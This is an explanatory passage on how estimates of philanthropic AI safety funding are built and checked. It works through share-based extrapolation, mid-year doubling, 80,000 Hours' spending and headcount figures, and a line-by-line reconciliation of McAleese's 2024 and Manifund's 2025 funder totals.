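If the figure for the largest funder's spending is 10% too high, the estimated total for the field is also 10% too high. If the figure for that funder's share of the total is 10% too high, the estimate is 9% too low. Equal percentage errors in the same direction cancel out, but errors in opposite directions compound. If the spending figure is 10% too high and the share is 10% too low, the estimate is 22% too high.

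Dividing the largest funder's giving by its estimated share of the field works better when that share is large, because an error of the same number of percentage points then changes the total less. Using 80% when the true share is 70% makes the total 12.5% too low, while using 40% when the true share is 30% makes it 25% too low.

Using the largest funder's giving as the field's total means setting s, the funder's share of that total, to 1. If the true share is 72%, the estimate misses 28% of the money.

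The table below applies several shares to the $409 million that Manifund lists for Coefficient in 2025, the broadest figure available for that year.

| Share | Where the share comes from | Total (arithmetic) | Implied giving by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Treating Coefficient as the whole field | $409 million | $0 |
| 79% | Three funders in 2024 | $518 million | $109 million |
| 72% | Manifund's 2025 column | $568 million | $159 million |
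| 57% | McAleese's full 2024 table | $718 million | $309 million |
| 50% | Half of all giving | $818 million | $409 million |
| 42% | A reader's 2024 projection | $974 million | $565 million |

The 72% can't be used to check Manifund's total of $566 million, because it comes from dividing $409 million by that total. Dividing $409 million by 72% gives the same total again, apart from rounding. The formula adds information only when the share comes from another year or another source.

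### Why the shares for 2024 differ

Three of the shares in the table describe Open Philanthropy in the same year, and all three come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and its comments. McAleese's $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy is 79% of the giving by his three main funders, but 57% of his full table. The reader's projection has $80 million for Open Philanthropy out of $189 million, or 42%. The reader labels that $80 million "Projected from past amount", and it is 26% higher than McAleese's later count.

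Part of the difference comes from government and company money. Removing the National Science Foundation, OpenAI's grants and the company-backed AI Safety Fund from McAleese's table leaves $88.3 million and raises Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 72%. An estimate of total philanthropy should use the share that excludes government and company money.

Missing donors are harder to correct for. Adding $30 million for Longview Philanthropy, the most it is likely to have directed in 2024, would lower the largest funder's share from 72% to 54%. Leaving a donor out of the table used to calculate that share always makes the share too high, so dividing by it gives a total that is too low.

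The figure for the largest funder can also be incomplete, which instead makes its share look too small. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with Coefficient's own $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 would raise the share from 72% to 87%, or from 54% to 75% with Longview included.

A grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, provided more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding. This gives only an upper limit for the total, which must be less than twice Good Ventures' giving. If the share was also above 50% in 2025, and all of Coefficient's $409 million came from Good Ventures, the total would be below $818 million. The same person wrote that organisations Good Ventures supports often get 80% of their funding from it, but that figure describes individual recipients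 and shouldn't be used as a share of the field.

### Using last year's share

The table tests the shortcut against published totals. It divides the largest funder's giving each year by that funder's share of the previous year's total, then compares the result with the total found by adding up each funder's giving. The figures for 2022 to 2024 cover only the three funders that McAleese counted in every year, and those for 2025 and 2026 use Manifund's totals.

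| Year | Largest funder | Previous year's share | Estimate (arithmetic) | Total from adding up funders | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | 86% | $53 million | $80.3 million | −33% |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | 57% | $112 million | $80.8 million | +38% |
| 2025 | $409 million | 79% | $518 million | $566.2 million | −9% |
| 2026 | $1 billion | 72% | $1.39 billion | $1.852 billion | −25% |

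The errors for 2023 and 2024 are large even though the list of funders stayed the same, because Open Philanthropy's share dropped from 86% to 57% and then went back up to 79%. The small error for 2025 is partly luck, because the 79% comes from a much shorter list of funders and a narrower selection of Open Philanthropy's grants. The 2026 row only compares one set of expectations with another.

Other donors sometimes give more because the largest one has pulled back, whereas the formula would predict that they give less. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then gave more in its main round than it had planned, partly because so many good projects were short of money.

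The share could also fall as new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) tries to persuade philanthropists to enter the field, and Manifund's figures imply that Coefficient's share will drop to 54% in 2026. Averaging the share over several years would smooth out swings like the one in 2023 but would lag behind a lasting change like this.

### Todd's estimate for 2019

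Benjamin Todd's estimate of $40 million for 2019, published by 80,000 Hours, also starts from the largest funder. But Todd added an amount for other donors instead of dividing by that funder's share of the total, so an error in the largest funder's figure changes the total by the same number of dollars.

For the first part, Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants to each cause from 2017 to 2019 and made minor adjustments, which gave about $260 million a year across all causes. For other donors to long-term causes and the effective altruism movement, he roughly added up giving by the medium-sized donors he knew about and rounded up to $30 million. He didn't spend long on this figure because it seemed small compared with Open Philanthropy's giving.

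The guess makes up a quarter of Todd's estimates for the causes it covers, which are AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks, other long-term work and the movement itself. Those estimates total about $120 million. Todd doesn't publish how much of the guess he assigned to AI. If it makes up a quarter of each category, about $30 million of the $40 million AI estimate came from Open Philanthropy's database and $10 million from the guess. Open Philanthropy's share would then be 75%, close to the later figures of 72% and 79%.

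On that assumption, halving the $30 million guess would lower the AI total to $35 million, and doubling it would raise the total to $50 million. The estimate is therefore a fairly reliable rough figure for giving connected with effective altruism. Todd left out donors who don't explicitly give as part of that movement, so the estimate doesn't cover all AI safety philanthropy.

The three-year average has a larger effect. The yearly totals for 2017 to 2019 in an early version of McAleese's spreadsheet range from $4.3 million to $63.8 million, but their average is $37.1 million, close to Todd's figure. Averaging also makes the estimate more representative of a typical year around 2018 than of 2019. If Todd's AI category included the 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, that grant accounted for $10 million of his $40 million and would have dropped out of an average for 2018 to 2020.

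McAleese's summary in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions the grants database but not the averaging or the guess. A reader who sees only the summary could easily think Todd counted $40 million of grants made in 2019.

Todd estimated animal welfare donations using a ratio between funds. One animal welfare fund had received about $9 million, while two funds covering long-term causes and the movement had received $11.6 million. Applying that ratio to his $30 million guess gave $23 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He checked this against Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities and believed it had influenced about $11 million. He thought it plausible that the $11 million was about half of the total. He describes no similar check for the $30 million, so an error in that guess affects both results.

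### Applying a long-run share to a new year

Sometimes even the largest funder's AI giving is unknown. One way to estimate it is to assume that AI received its usual share of the funder's total giving. McAleese calculates that Open Philanthropy had given about $2.8 billion since 2017, of which $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety.

The 12% share gives a poor estimate for 2025. Manifund cites Coefficient's statement that it directed over $1 billion across all causes that year, and 12% of $1 billion is $120 million. Coefficient's figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was $351 million, nearly three times as much. If Coefficient provided 72% of the field's funding, $120 million would imply a total of $167 million, less than a third of Manifund's estimate.

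A long-run share weights every past dollar equally, so it changes slowly when a funder's priorities change. The 12% is also based on McAleese's selection of grants, which was narrower than the work Coefficient included in its $351 million. Under Coefficient's broader definition, AI received about 35% of its 2025 giving, or slightly less because the total was at least $1 billion.

### Extending a trend

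McAleese also reports that funding in his chart rose by about $13 million a year on average. Adding that to his $111.2 million for 2024 gives a prediction of about $124 million for 2025. Manifund's total is more than four times as high. Different coverage and definitions explain some of the gap, but Coefficient's grants for technical safety alone came to $157 million, which is also more than the prediction.

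Using a percentage instead of a fixed amount wouldn't have helped much. McAleese's total rose by 38% between 2023 and 2024, mostly because he added funders, and another rise of 38% would still give only $154 million.

It is also unclear how McAleese calculated the $13 million. When someone averages yearly changes, all the years in the middle cancel out:

**Average yearly rise = (last year's total − first year's total) ÷ number of yearly steps**

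The chart covers ten yearly steps, from 2014 to 2024, and ends at $111.2 million, so the average rise could be at most $11.1 million a year, even if funding had started at zero. McAleese may have fitted a line through the points or kept a figure from an earlier version of the chart. The formula's result also depends heavily on which years come first and last.

### Doubling half a year

Estimates made partway through a year have a similar problem. Someone with six months of grant data can estimate the year's total by dividing the amount granted by the fraction of the year's giving they think those months contain. Doubling the amount assumes that the fraction is one half.

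In its July 2026 bulletin, Manifund based an estimate on Longview's giving to AI risk. A total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million "as of year-end" to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to get $354 million, which it rounded to $350 million. It was right to double the increase rather than the total, because the $266 million covered all of Longview's giving to AI risk since 2018.

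The starting figure looks too low, however. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, which would leave less than $29 million for all the years from 2018 to 2024, yet its giving in 2024 alone could have been close to $30 million. The website may not have added Longview's 2025 giving yet. In that case, about $60 million of the increase was given in 2025, leaving $117 million for the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $234 million for the full year.

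The November bulletin instead uses Longview's $200 million target, although a later job advertisement said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The target is still the better figure because it doesn't depend on when someone last updated a website.

A year-to-date figure can also look like a full-year total. Longview's appeal for its public fund, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, puts Longview's 2025 giving at over $50 million for all catastrophic risks. In the appeal, 2026 is still in the future, so Longview probably wrote it before the end of 2025. Longview's later figure for all its giving in 2025 was over $75 million.

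Doubling Manifund's own giving for the first half of 2026, about $3 million, gave a forecast of $6 million for the year. That was too low, because donors had already given $7.05 million by 1 November.

Even ten months of data may not be enough to estimate a full year's grants for a programme that is growing quickly. Manifund scales BlueDot's $9.14 million up to $11 million for the full year. But BlueDot started its larger career grants only in May, and its recorded grants rose by $1.18 million in the 17 days before 1 November. At that pace it would finish the year at about $13.4 million. Seventeen days is a short period, though, and the career grants hadn't risen at all in the two weeks before that.

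Doubling a mid-year total doesn't work for funders that give most of their money at one time of year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its main 2026 round on 30 September, so a June count would have missed nearly all of it. For such funders, it makes more sense to use the planned size of the round, although this fund has repeatedly exceeded its plans.

### Forecasts of future capital

Some very large figures for AI safety philanthropy describe money that people might give in future. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from the wealth of potential donors and estimates how much of it could reach "strict AI safety" each year. Its model reduces that wealth in steps, according to how much donors can turn into cash, how quickly they give it away, and how much of it they give to AI safety. It separately estimates how much money the field could use well.

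| Quantity in the model | Amount |
|---|---|
| Potential donors' assets | $310.7 billion |
| Funding in 2025, the baseline | $0.22 billion |
| Funding available in 2027 | $0.41 billion |
| Funding available in 2028 | $6.84 billion |
| Funding the field could use well in 2028 | $0.92 billion |

Almost all of the rise comes in 2028, because the model assumes that both of its main sources of money become available then. Anthropic's founders provide $3.68 billion that year and the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion. The foundation has much more wealth in the model ($221.5 billion, compared with $78.3 billion), but the founders give a larger share of theirs to AI safety each year (4.7%, compared with 1.4%).

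These assumptions matter more than the size of the donors' assets. Changing the founders' combined ownership of Anthropic by one percentage point changes yearly funding by about $326 million, which is more than the model's baseline for 2025. Raising the estimate of Anthropic employees' wealth from $10.9 billion to $60 billion would increase total assets to $359.8 billion but leave the main result of $6.84 billion unchanged, because that result doesn't include employees.

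Chuzeville calls this a scenario model, not a forecast. In the model, the $6.84 billion is money that donors might have available, not an estimate of spending. The field could use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028, and about $20 billion would build up unspent by the end of 2032. Manifund's $1.852 billion is an estimate of grants that donors expect to make, so a series of yearly totals that included both figures would mix two different measures.

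How steep the rise looks also depends heavily on the baseline. Projected funding in 2028 is 31 times the model's figure of $220 million for 2025, but only 12 times Manifund's 2025 total. The model's figure is lower than even Coefficient's $351 million, so the model must use a much narrower definition or omit many existing grants. Its limit on what the field could use in 2028 is half of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

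## Checking a figure quoted in career advice or a book

Many people first see a funding figure secondhand, in a careers guide, a book or a local group's website. To check it, they need to follow the footnote to the original estimate, find which year it covers, and look for a later version of the page. The 80,000 Hours spending figure shows why each step matters.

### The $50 million for 2020

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* came out in August 2022, but its figure of about $50 million is for 2020. The same paragraph estimates that around 300 people were working directly on the problem in 2022. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $167,000 per person, but this combines 2020 funding with a 2022 headcount.

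The source of the $50 million is harder to find. One copy of the profile's summary, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, includes three of its four footnotes, and none of them gives a source for that figure. The longest explains how Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, estimated the "billions" spent on making AI more capable. He started from DeepMind's 2020 expenses, about £1 billion, and guessed that this was 10% of the world total, which gives £10 billion. His final range runs from $1 billion to $340 billion, the AI sector's entire revenue in 2021.

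Hilton adds that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing the risks. But $1 billion is only 20 times Hilton's spending figure of $50 million. It is 100 times $10 million, the annual funding given in Robert Wiblin's 80,000 Hours profile, which American Security Today reposted. Hilton may have updated the spending figure but kept a comparison from older text.

A revised page can still contain an old figure. 80,000 Hours later raised its headcount estimate from 300 to 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000, but left the $50 million figure for 2020 unchanged. Someone who saw the new headcount could easily assume that the dollar figure was up to date too.

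Other websites then repeat whichever version they found. As of May 2025, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety* page gave the figure of 400 people and referred readers to 80,000 Hours for full references. The forum post *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* mostly paraphrases the profile but mixes in some of the poster's own thoughts, so a number found there needs checking against the profile.

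### Ord's range for the same year

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts spending for 2020 at $10–50 million. The book came out in 2020, so he must have made the estimate before the year was over. It is a rough range, not a sum of that year's grants.

The top of the range is five times the bottom, which is reasonable for a field where one grant can greatly change a yearly total. The $30 million that OpenAI received in 2017, for example, would have raised a total from $10 million to $40 million.

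Quoting only one end of the range hides this uncertainty. The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave $566.2 million in 2025, which is 57 times the bottom of Ord's range but only 11 times the top. A writer could use either multiple to describe the field's growth. McAleese's forum overview avoids this by giving Ord's full range.

Anyone who needs a single number could use the geometric mean, which is the square root of $10 million × $50 million, or about $22 million. It differs from both ends of the range by the same factor, about 2.2. The ordinary average, $30 million, is three times the bottom, but the top is only about 1.7 times the average.

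The 80,000 Hours figure of $50 million equals the top of Ord's range. Hilton could have taken it from Ord, rounded up Todd's $40 million for 2019, or made a separate estimate. Unless the source is found, it is safer not to treat the two figures as independent evidence for the same total.

### The move from money to headcount

80,000 Hours has since replaced the 2022 profile. The neglectedness section of 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) has no spending figure and counts people instead. The later overview article from 80,000 Hours does the same. Both use the last two estimates below:

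| Estimate | When | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 | August 2022 | People working directly on reducing existential risks from AI |
| About 400 | Later version of the 2022 profile | The same group |
| 1,100 | September 2025 | Full-time workers at organisations that describe their work as AI safety |
| "A few thousand" | 2025 | People working on major AI risks, including risks other than power-seeking AI |

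The increase from 300 to a few thousand partly reflects a wider definition. For the first estimate, Hilton used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and guessed what share of each organisation's staff worked directly on existential risks. When readers of the forum post were surprised by the low number, Hilton explained that he had been strict and had left out people still training for the work and everyone at 80,000 Hours, including himself.

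His 90% range was also wide, from about 100 to 1,500 people. The 2025 count of 1,100 falls inside that range, so you can't tell from the two estimates alone how much the field grew. It almost certainly grew, but the increase could be much smaller or larger than the 3.7 times you get by dividing 1,100 by 300.

The 1,100 comes from a separate analysis by McAleese. According to a footnote in 80,000 Hours' article on ranking problems, he counted about 600 technical and 500 nontechnical workers. 80,000 Hours cites this total as evidence that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems act as intended and limiting the damage if they don't. That research is mostly technical, so McAleese's count would support a figure closer to 600.

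Another footnote in the ranking article is attached to the wrong claim. 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people work on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, but the footnote cites a book on economic history as the source of a graph. The same citation appears earlier in the article beside a graph of world income, where it belongs. The estimate could still be right, but the footnote doesn't support it.

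80,000 Hours doesn't explain in either neglectedness section why it stopped using money as the measure. One likely reason is that a careers organisation mainly needs to know how many people already do the work. Another is that a headcount can include company staff whose salaries nobody publishes. Money may also be a poor guide to what limits the field. Hilton named mentoring as a bottleneck in 2022, because there were few senior people to train newcomers.

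Comparing fields by headcount can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours compares the few thousand people working on AI risks with the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The charity's figure covers all employees, including those in administration and fundraising, and the sources for it give totals from 3,000 to 4,459. The charity says it has more than 1,000 scientists. Comparing all of one field's staff with only the specialists in another makes the second field look smaller than it is.

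The comparison still works because the Nature Conservancy alone is about the same size as the whole AI risk field by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and it is only one of many environmental organisations.

### The one current dollar figure

The article on ranking problems contains a newer estimate. A chart from 80,000 Hours lists yearly spending of $1 billion on AI alignment and control, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics, and $100 billion on climate change.

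According to a footnote, all three amounts are order-of-magnitude estimates, meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. They cover only government and grant funding. 80,000 Hours chose upper estimates for AI and pandemics to avoid exaggerating how neglected these problems are, and it acknowledges that the true amounts could be much lower.

80,000 Hours gives no year for the $1 billion. Several of the article's footnotes link to copies of web pages archived in January 2026, the latest on 23 January, so 80,000 Hours must have edited the article on or after that date, though it may not have revised the $1 billion then.

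The $1 billion figure works as an upper estimate for 2025, since it is 1.8 times the bulletin's sum. It looks too low for 2026, when the bulletin's funders expect to give $1.852 billion, although some of that is for work other than alignment and control. It holds as an order-of-magnitude estimate for both years.

Percentages need the same checks as dollar amounts. In the same article, 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for ending factory farming at about $400 million a year, or 0.03% of all philanthropic funding in the United States. But it also puts American giving in 2024 at about $592 billion, and $400 million is 0.07% of that. The 0.03% comes from a November 2020 report, so it is probably older than the $400 million figure.

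### Testing money against headcount

Dividing a funding total by a headcount quickly shows whether the two could describe the same field in the same year. The table below gives the result for several combinations, using 3,000 for "a few thousand".

| Money | People | Money per person (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million for 2020 | 300 | $167,000 |
| $50 million for 2020 | 1,100 | $45,000 |
| $566.2 million for 2025 | 1,100 | $515,000 |
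| $566.2 million for 2025 | 3,000 | $189,000 |

Neither 2025 result is the cost of employing someone in the field, because many of the people counted work at AI companies, which pay their salaries, while the $566.2 million covers only philanthropy. Removing company staff from the headcount would raise the amount per person. If a third of the 1,100 worked at companies, for example, the average for the remaining 733 people would be $772,000.

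That is far more than most nonprofits spend per employee, so the money must also pay for other things. Some of it is for later years, including most of the three-year grant to BlueDot. Grants also pay for computing, events and training programmes, whose participants may not be counted among the 1,100. That count also leaves out people at organisations that work on AI risks without calling it AI safety.

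The result for 3,000 people, $189,000, looks more realistic. At McAleese's two ratios of nonprofit expenses to wages, 1.6 and 3.3, it would cover a salary of about $118,000 or $57,000. But this may be a coincidence, because the total still leaves out company salaries and includes money for later years.

The test is better at finding figures that don't belong together. For example, $50 million spread across 1,100 people is only about $45,000 each for salary, office space and computing. A reader who sees both numbers in the same article has reason to suspect that the funding figure is several years older than the headcount, or that other employers pay most of the people.

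Dividing a funding total by the number of people in the field can't confirm that the total is right. With Hilton's range of 100 to 1,500 people, the 2020 funding comes to between $33,000 and $500,000 per person, and much of that range is plausible.

### Whether an outdated figure weakens the neglectedness argument

The bulletin's total for 2025 is 11 times the $50 million for 2020, so someone who still quotes the older figure as current understates yearly funding by a factor of more than ten, even allowing for some differences in what the two totals include.

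A common reply is that this doesn't matter, because other fields receive so much more. The reply is right about the largest comparisons. Climate change receives about $100 billion in the chart from 80,000 Hours, which is 2,000 times $50 million and still 177 times the 2025 sum. But that compares government money and grants for climate change with philanthropy alone for AI. Comparing philanthropy with philanthropy gives much smaller differences:

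| Field | Philanthropic funding | Compared with $50 million for AI | Compared with $566.2 million | Compared with $1.852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $6–10 billion | 120–200 times | 11–18 times | 3–5 times |
| Pandemic prevention | $1 billion | 20 times | 1.8 times | 0.5 times |
| Ending factory farming | $400 million | 8 times | 0.7 times | 0.2 times |

The funding amounts come from 80,000 Hours, and the comparisons are arithmetic. Climate philanthropy is larger than AI safety philanthropy in every column. Pandemic prevention received more than AI safety in 2025, but if its funding stayed the same, it would receive only about half as much as AI safety in 2026. Factory farming already received less than AI safety in 2025. An article that used the $50 million figure would rank both pandemic prevention and factory farming incorrectly against AI safety.

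The reversal for pandemics is even clearer with a narrower definition of pandemic work. 80,000 Hours thinks probably less than $100 million goes to the most effective work on worst-case pandemics. A total of $100 million would be twice the old AI figure but less than a fifth of the new one.

Safety funding is still tiny compared with spending on AI development when both figures are updated. Hilton's central guess of £10 billion for development in 2020 was more than 200 times the $50 million safety figure. 80,000 Hours now puts investment in more powerful AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and even $200 billion would be about 350 times the 2025 safety figure. The two development figures may not cover the same costs, so the rise in the ratio isn't a reliable trend.

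An outdated total does the most damage when someone uses it to calculate how much good extra money would do. In a footnote to the ranking article, 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a field's resources achieves the same amount. The value of one more dollar is then:

**Value of an extra dollar = constant for the problem ÷ money the problem already receives**

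If AI risk and global health had the same constant, and AI risk received 1% as much money, an extra dollar for AI risk would do 100 times as much good. If AI risk really received 10% as much, the extra dollar would do only 10 times as much good. A tenfold error in the funding figure therefore causes a tenfold error in the result, though AI risk comes out ahead both times.

80,000 Hours considers this calculation along with how serious each problem is and how easy it is to make progress. Its estimate that work on AI risk could do 100 times as much good is an attempt to balance all of these. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its overview article that factory farming seems even more neglected than AI risk, but it ranks AI higher, largely because of how much harm an AI catastrophe could do.

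The ranking article also includes a calculation that needs no funding figure, so an outdated total doesn't affect it. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk by 1%. If that counts as saving 1% of the world's 8 billion people, they would save 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. This result depends on the guess about what 10,000 people could achieve. If they lowered the risk by only 0.01%, they would save 80 lives each.

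## Reconciling two published totals line by line

Matching the rows of two totals usually shows why they differ. This is fairly easy when both tables cover the same year, but harder across years because real growth gets mixed in with changes in coverage and in how categories are defined.

### Two tables for 2024

The comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* contain two tables of AI safety funding for 2024. A reader made one from the post and a few other sources, before anyone knew how much funders would give that year, and it totals $189 million. McAleese made the other in January 2025 from grant data, and his total is $111.2 million.

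The reader first gave a total of $169 million and corrected it after someone else checked the sum. The $20 million mistake was larger than the difference between the two tables' figures for Open Philanthropy, so it is worth adding up the rows before comparing anything else.

| Source | Reader's projection | McAleese's count | Difference (arithmetic) | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million | −$16.4 million | Forecast |
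| Future of Life Institute | $30 million | $5 million | −$25 million | Forecast |
| AI companies | $30 million | Not included | −$30 million | Coverage |
| All other sources (arithmetic) | $49 million | $42.6 million | −$6.4 million | Mostly coverage |
| **Total** | **$189 million** | **$111.2 million** | **−$77.8 million** | |

Forecasts account for $41.4 million of the gap, or 53%, and the other $36.4 million is mostly coverage.

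The forecast for the Future of Life Institute was the furthest off. The reader who made it started from a cryptocurrency gift of about $600 million, assumed the institute could turn half of it into cash, and spread the resulting $300 million over ten years, or $30 million a year. Another reader put the gift at over $500 million and assumed the institute would spend 10% of it each year, or more than $50 million.

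People replying to the table disagreed about the $30 million. One thought the institute didn't know how to spend its money and would give far less. Another suggested it could distribute about $20 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the institute gave only $1 million to that fund's 2024 round for computer chips.

McAleese's $5 million is also an estimate, but later evidence supports a figure of that size. Manifund found that the institute's 2025 grants totaled $7.08 million, less than a quarter of the reader's projection for the year before. The size of a donor's fortune does not reliably predict how much it grants in any one year.

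The forecast for Open Philanthropy looks too high only under McAleese's definition of AI safety funding. It was higher than McAleese's figure for either 2022 or 2023, but less than half of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

The $30 million for AI companies is purely a difference in coverage. McAleese estimated a similar amount for companies' safety teams in 2023 but left it out of his 2024 table. Removing the $30 million from the reader's table lowers the total to $159 million and closes 39% of the gap.

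The difference in the last row is small because larger differences partly cancel out. McAleese includes $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI, which the reader left out, as someone pointed out in a reply. The reader includes the British government's taskforce on advanced AI models, which McAleese leaves out. Without OpenAI's grants, McAleese's total is $32.7 million, which is $16.3 million less than the reader's.

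The reader wasn't sure how many years the taskforce's £100 million covered. At the exchange rate McAleese uses for another British programme, £100 million is about $128 million. Since all the other sources, including the taskforce, total $49 million, the reader can't have assigned more than about 38% of the taskforce's money to 2024. Using the full amount would have raised the projection by at least $79 million, more than the gap between the tables.

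Neither table gives a good final figure for 2024. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund grants missing from McAleese's count would narrow the gap to about $65 million.

### From $80.8 million in 2024 to $566.2 million in 2025

Comparing McAleese's three main funders in 2024 with Manifund's 2025 column gives a much larger gap of $485.4 million:

| Funder | McAleese, 2024 | Manifund, 2025 | Difference (arithmetic) |
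|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | $63.6 million | $409 million | +$345.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | $35 million | +$21.8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | $1.2 million | −$2.8 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Not included | $60 million | +$60 million |
| Macroscopic | Not included | $30 million | +$30 million |
| AISTOF | Not included | $15 million | +$15 million |
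| Schmidt Sciences | Not included | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Manifund | Not included | $6 million | +$6 million |
| **Total** | **$80.8 million** | **$566.2 million** | **+$485.4 million** |

The five funders that appear only in Manifund's column account for $121 million of the gap, or 25%. Not all of that is a change in coverage, because some of these funders also gave more in 2025 than in 2024.

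Longview gave at most about $30 million in 2024, and Manifund gave $1.5 million. AISTOF probably gave no more than $7 million, because Manifund estimates in its Trace database that AISTOF has given $47 million since it started, including $40 million in 2025 and 2026. Schmidt Sciences announced its $10 million programme in February 2025, so its 2024 figure was probably close to zero.

Macroscopic's giving in 2024 is the main unknown. If it gave $30 million in both years, the five funders gave at most about $68.5 million in 2024. At least $52.5 million of the $121 million would then be growth.

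Longview's row may also include money already counted in Coefficient's row. McAleese left Longview out of his table because it was a smaller funder and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, but he doesn't say how much. If half of Longview's $60 million came from Coefficient and was also in Coefficient's grant lists, subtracting that half would lower the 2025 total by 5%.

### Separating growth from a wider boundary

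The three funders that appear in both columns account for the other $364.4 million. Finding out how much of that is growth requires measuring their 2024 giving by the same rules as their 2025 giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recorded giving across all causes and programmes fell from $40.6 million to $35 million, although the 2025 list may still be incomplete. But its giving to AI alone appears to have risen slightly, from about $26 million to $29.5 million.

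The Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell under either boundary. Across all causes it dropped from $5.4 million to $1.2 million.

Coefficient's total is much harder to reconcile. The most direct method would be to add up the 2024 grants listed for its AI fund and its GCR Opportunities Fund, as Manifund did for 2025. The estimates below are instead bounds based on Coefficient's own yearly totals.

The $168 million for 2024 comes from the same series as the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2025. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $58 million higher, mainly because the two funds also support other work. How much the two funds gave in 2024 therefore depends on how much other work they supported that year:

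| Assumption about other work in 2024 | Giving by the two funds in 2024 | Added by the wider boundary | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $168 million | $104.4 million | $241 million |
| Same proportion as in 2025 | $195.8 million | $132.2 million | $213.2 million |
| Same dollar amount as in 2025 | $226 million | $162.4 million | $183 million |

Growth therefore explains between $183 million and $241 million of Coefficient's $345.4 million increase, or 53% to 70%. The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, because the other work probably grew along with everything else. The true figure could fall outside this range, since Coefficient's public lists omit some grants.

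Other evidence suggests that much of the increase isn't growth. Coefficient Giving says the GCR Opportunities Fund has given more than $400 million over its history. Only $131 million of that appears under 2025 and 2026, so the fund must have given roughly $270 million or more in earlier years. McAleese would have missed much of this money if he looked only at Open Philanthropy's AI category.

Part of the difference that appears to come from a broader definition of AI safety may instead come from missing grants. A separate count of Open Philanthropy's database found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024, whereas Coefficient now reports $46 million for technical work that year. The two figures may be based on different definitions of technical work, but the database may also have been incomplete when the grants were counted. McAleese's $63.6 million figure could be too low for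 the same reason.

A full recount could use Manifund's method of including every grant in both funds, which requires no judgement about individual grants. A recount of AI grants alone would be slower. For example, Good Ventures lists three grants from September and October 2024 under the single heading "Global Catastrophic Risks":

- $940,287 for Meridian's operating costs
- $400,000 for the Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance
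- $189,000 for a mentorship programme and online courses run by Carreras con Impacto

The governance grant is clearly about AI, but McAleese's definition covers research, so it might exclude the grant. The titles of the other two grants don't show how much of the work is about AI, so someone would have to look up each organisation.

Growth in Coefficient's figure also may not mean that Moskovitz and Tuna gave that much more. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger describes 2024 as the year Open Philanthropy began supporting other funders on a large scale. Some of the 2025 money could have come from those funders.

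Using the middle estimate for Coefficient, the three funders' increase divides as follows:

| Funder | McAleese, 2024 | 2024 by Manifund's rules | Manifund, 2025 | Wider boundary and missing grants | Change in giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $63.6 million | $195.8 million | $409 million | +$132.2 million | +$213.2 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | $40.6 million | $35 million | +$27.4 million | −$5.6 million |
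| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | $5.4 million | $1.2 million | +$1.4 million | −$4.2 million |
| **Total (arithmetic)** | **$80.8 million** | **$241.8 million** | **$445.2 million** | **+$161 million** | **+$203.4 million** |

About 56% of the $364.4 million is growth, with a range of 48% to 63% using the low and high estimates for Coefficient. The three funders' giving grew about 1.8-fold, whereas comparing the published figures directly would imply 5.5-fold growth.

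### Why the order of the steps matters

How much of the difference between the totals is attributed to growth and how much to the wider boundary also depends on which is calculated first. The table above widens the boundary for 2024 and then measures growth. Someone could instead measure growth under McAleese's narrow boundary and then widen the boundary for 2025.

To reverse the steps for Coefficient, suppose that the grants McAleese counted grew at the same rate as Coefficient's own series, which rose by a factor of 2.09. His $63.6 million would then become $132.9 million in 2025:

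| Order | Growth | Wider boundary | Growth as a share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary first, then growth | $213.2 million | $132.2 million | 62% |
| Growth first, then boundary | $69.3 million | $276.1 million | 20% |

Both versions start at $63.6 million and end at $409 million, and neither contains a mistake. They differ in how they classify $143.9 million, the growth in grants that only the wider boundary includes. This money counts as growth if the boundary is widened first, and as part of the boundary change if it is widened last.

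The better order depends on the question. Widening the boundary first shows how much more Coefficient gave to all the work in Manifund's figure, while measuring growth first shows the increase for only the kind of work McAleese counted, which is about $69 million.

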